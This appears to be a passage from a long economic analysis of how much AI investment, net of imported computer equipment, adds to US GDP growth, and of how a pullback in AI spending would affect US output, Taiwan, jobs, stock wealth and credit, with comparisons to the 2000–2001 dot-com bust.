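Politano's estimate of 0.2 points for 2025 looks reasonable next to other estimates. TD put the full-year contribution at about zero, and Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, called it "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year*. The Bank of Italy's figures for the first three quarters average nearly 0.4. An average over several quarters is also more reliable than a single quarter's figure, because companies may import equipment in one quarter and install it in the next.

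Percentage-point contributions to growth are safer to compare than shares of growth, because GDP figures change so much after publication. Growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 1.4% when TD made its estimate but is now 0.2%, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*. Growth in the second quarter of 2025 was revised from the 3.8% Politano cited to 4%.

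Some economists still attribute a large share of growth to AI after subtracting imports. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley compares the second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier and puts AI's share of growth at about a third. The share is 50% on his broadest definition before subtracting imports, 44% if he counts only computers and software, and 36% after he subtracts net imports of computers and chips.

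Two of Knightley's choices probably push his result up. He treats most of the growth in software spending as AI spending. He also adjusts imports for inflation using a price index for electronic components. Those prices have soared, so the adjustment removes much of the increase in the import bill from his calculation. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, puts the direct boost at only about 0.2 points.

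### The third quarter of 2026

The US economy grew at an annualized 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the first estimate, which put growth at 3.4%, investment in information processing equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

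Both AI investment and AI imports are higher in the revised data. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds the two were about equal. By his count, computers and software therefore added roughly nothing to growth in one of the strongest quarters in years, after subtracting imports. He had already called the effect "a wash" in August, except in the second quarter of 2026, in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026).

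Chinn's calculation leaves out data center construction, which has much more American content. In a $31 trillion economy, this year's $49.7 billion rise in construction spending adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, before adjusting for inflation and for imported cooling and electrical equipment. AI's direct contribution in the third quarter was therefore probably small but positive.

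The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that AI investment was holding the US economy back, citing an estimate by analysts at Euler that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. This repeats the mistake of counting the $80 of foreign parts in the server but not the $100 purchase. If Chinn is right, AI investment added about as much to growth as the imports subtracted.

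Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made the opposite case in November. He estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That is close to Soto and colleagues' estimate for the first quarter before subtracting imports, and far above any estimate for 2025 that subtracts them.

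American demand grew faster than American output. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at 5.8% in the third quarter, according to the BEA. Imports met part of that demand, and exports fell. AI also contributed to strong consumer spending by raising the value of wealthier households' stocks, an effect that none of these investment estimates include.

### What the data centers sell

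Politano concluded in February that AI investments would speed up American growth only if they proved productive once in use. After a data center opens, its operator sells computing and AI services, which also count toward GDP. Unlike the servers, these services are mostly produced in the US.

How AI services enter GDP depends on who buys them. A ChatGPT subscription for personal use is consumption. Computing time that an AI developer rents to train a model can count as research investment. The Defense Department's use of Microsoft's cloud is government spending, and a foreign company's use of an American data center is an export. But if a carmaker buys AI services to run its production line, they are an input, like steel, and add to GDP only if the carmaker produces more or better cars.

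Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that sales by new data centers could add as much to GDP as the investment in them. They start with the cost of a rack of 72 advanced AI chips, which is about $4.5 million including its share of the land, building and cooling. Cloud companies advertise rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, and it costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At the lowest of those rents, the time needed to recover the cost is

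$4.5 million ÷ ($6.6 million − $0.2 million) ≈ 0.7 years

They conclude that a fully used data center pays for itself in about a year, so its annual sales are similar in size to its cost.

That is probably much too optimistic, because it assumes that data centers run at full capacity and that customers pay advertised prices, although large customers negotiate their own. Equipment that earned back its cost in one year and lasted six would return about 83% a year after depreciation, whereas Amazon's cloud business earned about 22% on its recent investment, even by the generous estimate in the previous section. Adding back depreciation over six years brings Amazon's return to about $39 a year for every $100 invested. That is still nearly twice the $20 that buying the server added to GDP in the first example, and it continues for as long as the equipment is in use.

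Industry figures suggest that these sales were already growing in 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues find that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together added about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. Data processing, which is roughly the computing infrastructure industry in Politano's figures, accounted for only 0.14 points of the second-quarter total. Politano's figure for that industry in the third quarter is 0.57 points, about four times as much. However, these industries also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, and the third-quarter jump may not last.

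Carpinelli and colleagues also assume that most AI services go to final users, because other businesses had only begun to adopt AI. They acknowledge that no data show the actual split. Business use has grown quickly since they wrote in January, so other companies probably now use a larger share of what data centers sell as an input to their own work. The effect of that share on GDP depends on how much more those companies produce with it.

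## What a pullback would do to the US economy

Politano has written little about what would happen if the AI boom ended badly. His clearest statement is in the October 2025 Apricitas post on tariffs, which argues that the Trump administration is gambling the economy on AI. If the administration is wrong, he writes, the US will be left with "a bunch of distressed assets" (assets that would sell for far less than they cost) and will have invested far too little in projects that mattered more. He put the waste at "tens of billions of dollars", a small sum even then compared with what companies were spending.

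Politano warned in February 2026 about companies whose models fall behind. A month later, he wrote in *Taiwan's Modern Miracle* (2026) that any reversal for AI companies would hit Taiwan "extra hard".

Politano doesn't appear to have forecast a bust or estimated what one would cost. His archive page lists no post on the subject up to October 25, and his September post, *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), is about jobs in media and the arts. Fortune (2025) quoted a LinkedIn post of his, but it is about blue-collar job losses. The calculations below are based on his figures but are not his own.

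### Direct spending

Suppose that spending on data center construction and computers fell by half from the levels in Politano's February count, and software spending fell by a tenth. Suppose also that Americans do all the construction and software work but produce only 10–20% of the value of the computers. The 10–20% is a guess at what Politano means when he says that the "vast majority" of computer investment comes from imports.

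| Type of spending | Annual level | Assumed cut | Fall in spending | Fall in US output | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction | $42 billion | 50% | $21 billion | $21 billion | 0.07% |
| Computers | $270 billion | 50% | $135 billion | $14–27 billion | 0.04–0.09% |
| Software | $750 billion | 10% | $75 billion | $75 billion | 0.25% |
| Total | $1,062 billion | 22% | $231 billion | $110–123 billion | 0.36–0.41% |

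Halving the spending on buildings and computers would remove $156 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. But most of that loss would fall on foreign manufacturers, so US output would drop by only 0.11–0.16%. A much milder cut in software spending would reduce US output more, because Americans write most of the software. The software estimate is also the least certain in the table, because nobody knows how much of the $750 billion in software spending depends on AI.

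The boom has grown since February, so a pullback now would reduce US output more. If spending on buildings and computers has reached about 1.6% of GDP, as estimated earlier, halving it would reduce output by 0.23–0.30%, roughly twice the loss shown in the table. Most of the extra loss comes from construction, which has grown steeply and is mostly American work.

A pullback in AI spending would slow growth by more than the resulting fall in output, because the economy would also lose the boost it had been getting. Politano estimated that AI spending added about 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2025. If a pullback then subtracted 0.4 points, growth would be 0.6 points lower than in 2025.

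These numbers cover only the first round of losses. Builders and programmers who lost their jobs would spend less, and if companies cut back because customers weren't paying for AI, existing data centers would sell less too. But a pullback would also free workers and electricity for other uses, and interest rates would probably fall. Furman guesses that growth elsewhere could make up about half of the loss.

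### Taiwan

In the illustration, foreign suppliers lose $108–122 billion of sales a year. Taiwan would bear much of that loss. If it lost half of its $160 billion a year in AI-related sales to the US, its total exports, which Politano puts at over $63 billion a month, would fall by more than a tenth.

Taiwan has little else to fall back on. Manufacturing makes up nearly 40% of its economy, the highest share since the late 1980s, and Politano describes a "two-track economy" in which chip workers prosper while everyone else gets by. Chan (2026) reports in *‘We do not believe this is a bubble’* that C.C. Wei, chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about a possible bubble. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion this year, and Wei said that investing it carelessly would be a disaster for the company.

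Some of TSMC's investment is in Arizona, so a pullback in Taiwan would also affect US construction. In February, companies were building electrical and electronics factories in the US at a rate of $95 billion a year, according to Apricitas. Politano's $1 trillion total doesn't include this factory spending, which was more than twice the spending on data center construction.

### Jobs

Technology companies hired little during the boom, so they would have few new jobs to cut in a pullback. Apricitas' *The 'No Hire' Economy* reports that tech employment at the end of 2025 was about 100,000 below its late-2023 level. In Apricitas' *California Keeps Losing Tech Jobs*, Politano had already called the decline the largest and longest since the dot-com bust. He thought AI was probably responsible for some of it, though the downturn began before ChatGPT.

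The more exposed jobs are in construction, electrical work and chipmaking. Since late 2019, electricians and electrical contractors have added nearly 150,000 jobs, electrical equipment makers 49,000 and builders of power and communication lines 35,000, according to the Apricitas post on electricity. Even if a pullback erased all these gains, the loss would be about 0.15% of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs. It would probably erase only some of them, since part of the growth came before the AI boom and part came from work for factories, homes and solar farms.

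The effect on chip factories is harder to judge. Apricitas reports that US chip production rose 30% between ChatGPT's launch and early 2026, while the capacity to produce chips rose 55%. The share of capacity in use must therefore have fallen by about a sixth, even though AI demand was booming. New plants often take time to reach full production, so the drop isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, but the industry would already have spare capacity when a pullback began.

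Laid-off workers' chances of finding other jobs would depend on when the pullback came. Politano's "no hire" post describes a job market in which companies laid off few people but hired as slowly as in 2013. Fortune (2026) reports that the hiring rate then fell to 3.1% in February 2026, the lowest since April 2020. Politano warned that employment would start to shrink unless hiring picked up. Hiring has since picked up in at least manufacturing, where Roberts (2026), in *AI*, cites a September business survey showing the strongest hiring since February 2021.

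Residential contractors, a group that includes electricians and plumbers, lost nearly 55,000 jobs over a year, according to *America is Losing Blue Collar Jobs* (2026), even as the total number of electricians rose to a record. Data centers and other large projects presumably made up for some of the lost work. In a pullback, electricians on those projects would be looking for jobs in a weak housing market. New homebuilding was down nearly 10% and commercial construction 13%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI bubble is getting closer to popping*.

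The same article reports that more than 80% of contractors had openings, partly because immigration raids had reduced the supply of workers. Most skilled electricians would therefore probably find work, though perhaps not near the data centers they had been building, which are concentrated in Texas and the mid-Atlantic states.

### Stock prices and credit

Politano's point about imports doesn't apply to the stock market. Taiwan loses most of the income when a company cancels an order for Taiwanese servers, but many of the shareholders who lose money when the company's shares fall are American households.

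AI-related firms made up 40% of the value of the US stock market in 2025, up from 24% in 2022, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). Shareholders tend to spend more when share prices rise, which economists call a wealth effect, but estimates of its size vary a lot.

The largest estimate comes from the Banque de France economists Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*. Their statistical model of US consumer spending from 1990 to 2019 uses income, government transfers, credit, unemployment, share prices and household wealth. It treats the wealth of the richest fifth of households separately because those households spend a different share of each extra dollar. Applied to 2025, the model attributes about half of that year's 2.1% growth in consumption to rising wealth. Since consumption is nearly 70% of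 GDP, that is about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth. The estimate covers all kinds of household wealth, so AI accounts for only part of it.

Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that households' holdings of the seven largest technology stocks gained $3.8 trillion in 2025 and that this gain added 0.3 points to GDP growth in the fourth quarter, Fortune (2026) reports. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, puts the wealth effect on US growth in 2025 at only 0.1 points.

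Using Bigot and Espic's result, Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser that if household wealth stopped growing, it would take about one percentage point off consumption growth and two-thirds of a point off GDP growth. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat for the year. On these numbers, an ordinary market dip would hurt US growth more than all the spending cuts in the illustration. But Chinn's calculation depends on the highest of the estimates.

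Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses a simpler rule, that each dollar of lost stock wealth reduces consumption by about two cents:

$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP

The same rule applied to Pantheon's $3.8 trillion gives about 0.25% of GDP, close to Pantheon's own figure, so two cents looks like a reasonable middle estimate. Bivens thinks a $10 trillion loss in one year would be a heavy drag but probably wouldn't push a healthy economy into recession. Housing wealth has at least twice the effect on spending, which is one reason the 2008 crash did so much more damage.

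Adding Bivens' 0.65% to the spending cuts in the illustration gives a loss of about 1% of GDP. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to the estimate Politano used, so it could still grow despite such a loss if nothing else went wrong.

State budgets would also suffer. California has few data centers planned, but its income and corporate taxes depend heavily on technology companies' profits, salaries and capital gains, according to Politano's Apricitas post on the state. The AI boom had helped its tax receipts recover from their 2023 lows.

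The effects of a pullback through credit are harder to quantify. AI companies have borrowed more as their spare cash has shrunk. Aldasoro and colleagues report that these companies raised $243 billion through bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2023 and about 8% of all bonds issued by non-financial companies. AI-related firms also owed about $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies as banks do. That debt made up 8% of the funds' loans.

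Losses on that scale would hurt some lenders but would be much less dangerous than bad mortgages were in 2008. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said an AI bust probably wouldn't cause a systemic crisis, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. At that time, though, the hyperscalers still paid for most of their spending out of current income. The weakest borrowers may be further down the supply chain. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns in *Progress and peril* (2026) that the engineering and construction firms building data centers have comparatively weak finances and would be exposed if the hyperscalers cut back.

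The IMF has also modeled a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI stocks and tighter credit reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points (*Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom*, 2026). It adds that the loss could be larger if technology investment fell sharply and share prices dropped further, with the extra damage concentrated in the US and Asia. This worse case is closer to what "bust" means here, but the IMF gives no number for it.

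### The 2000–2001 bust

The end of the dot-com boom is the best recent example of how these effects combine. Share prices fell first, beginning in March 2000. Computer imports peaked later that year, one quarter before computer investment did, according to Econbrowser's *The AI Boom* (2026). A recession lasted from March to November 2001. Jobs took much longer to come back, and Politano compares the 2025 job market with the "jobless recovery" that followed.

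Imports could give an early warning again, because most servers have to be imported before they can be installed. In the first four months of 2026, imports of computers, chips and related equipment were 59% higher than a year earlier, and the third-quarter GDP data show no decline. But one episode is weak evidence that imports generally give early warning. Tariffs also make the signal less reliable now. If importers rush in equipment ahead of the tariffs the government is considering, imports will fall afterwards even if the boom continues.

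The 2001 recession was mild, and some differences between then and now suggest an AI bust would be milder still. American factories made more of the country's computers and telecom equipment in 2000 than they do now, so the US probably bore more of the direct loss then. Many of the companies that failed had little or no revenue, as Duke University notes, whereas the hyperscalers are very profitable.

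Other differences from 2001 could make a pullback more damaging. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which helped homebuilding and car sales hold up. It may not be able to cut so freely this time. BIS reports that in June 2026 investors expected the Fed to raise rates, as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up energy prices. Consumer spending also depends more on share prices now. Bigot and Espic find that the influence of wealth on consumption has grown since the early 1990s and was close to its pre-2008 level in 2025.

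The BIS takes a gloomier view of the history, comparing AI with the canals of the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, American electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each case, it says, a real technical breakthrough attracted more money than it could repay, investment collapsed and the whole economy went into recession. It warns that disappointing returns could turn today's boom into a "protracted investment bust".

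The list includes only booms that ended badly, so it can't show how often booms end that way. The slump that followed the 1920s also had causes far bigger than electrification, including bank failures. Still, the dot-com case shows that falling imports are not enough to prevent a recession when share prices and investment drop together.

### What the boom would leave behind

Politano also worries about what the US failed to build during the boom. Tariffs raise the cost of most imported equipment but not of computers, which makes data centers cheaper relative to everything else. In his Apricitas tariff post, he gives the example of an aerospace factory, which pays tariffs on its machinery while a data center pays none on its servers.

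In an invented example, a factory and a data center each need $100 million of imported equipment. The factory would earn $10 million a year and the data center $9 million. Without tariffs, the factory is the better investment. A 15% tariff on only the factory's machinery raises its cost to $115 million and cuts its return to 8.7%, so investors choose the data center, which still returns 9%.

Politano reports that inflation-adjusted investment in buildings and other structures had "sunk" since the start of 2025 and that investment in industrial equipment had grown only slowly, while only electronics investment was booming. By January 2026 he found that factory construction had fallen more than 8% in a year. BNP Paribas' *Eco Perspectives* describes the same split between AI-related investment and the rest.

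The pattern fits his argument, but it also fits several other explanations. High interest rates discourage spending on long-lived buildings more than spending on computers that companies will replace in a few years. Factory construction had surged in 2022 and 2023 and was likely to fall once companies finished those plants. Politano blames cuts to industrial subsidies for some of the decline, and Gourinchas blames uncertainty about tariffs.

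Tariffs on machinery hurt factories, and taxing servers too would not make that machinery any cheaper. Exempting servers harms other industries only to the extent that data centers take workers, electricity, materials or financing that those industries would have used. That probably happens, especially with electricity, but Politano doesn't estimate how much. His evidence is a better argument for removing the other tariffs, which he recommends, than for ending the exemption.

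Aldasoro and colleagues find no sign that AI crowds out other investment. Among 32 economies, those better prepared for AI had higher total investment as a share of GDP, which suggests that the extra business investment didn't come at the expense of housing or public projects. This is weak evidence against Politano, because it compares total investment across countries and he is writing about the mix of business investment within one. The US could have high total investment and still build too few factories.

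A pullback would hurt the economy more if AI's share of investment keeps growing. Torsten Slok's figures put AI on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030 (Kotlikoff, 2026, *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*). Net investment excludes spending to replace worn-out assets, so it is much smaller than total investment, which makes AI's share look larger.

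Some of what the companies build would stay useful after a pullback. The buildings and power infrastructure, which make up about a third of the cost of a typical AI campus, would last for decades. The computing equipment would not hold its value as well. The fiber that telecom companies laid in the 1990s could sit unused for years and still be useful when customers came, but AI chips left idle that long would lose most of their value.

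Power plants and transmission lines would lose the least usefulness in a pullback. Politano argues in the Apricitas electricity post that the US "was always going to need more power investment" and was struggling to meet demand well before the AI boom. Household electricity prices have risen more than 40% since 2020. If data centers needed less power than expected, other customers could use much of the new supply, probably at lower prices. But some of it would be in the wrong place. Commercial electricity use in Virginia has risen about 45% since 2019, mostly because of data centers, and the state would have trouble replacing that demand quickly.

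When Politano wrote in October 2025, the US imposed substantial tariffs on transformers, batteries, switches and copper wiring, the equipment most likely to stay useful after a bust. It exempted servers, which would lose their value fastest.
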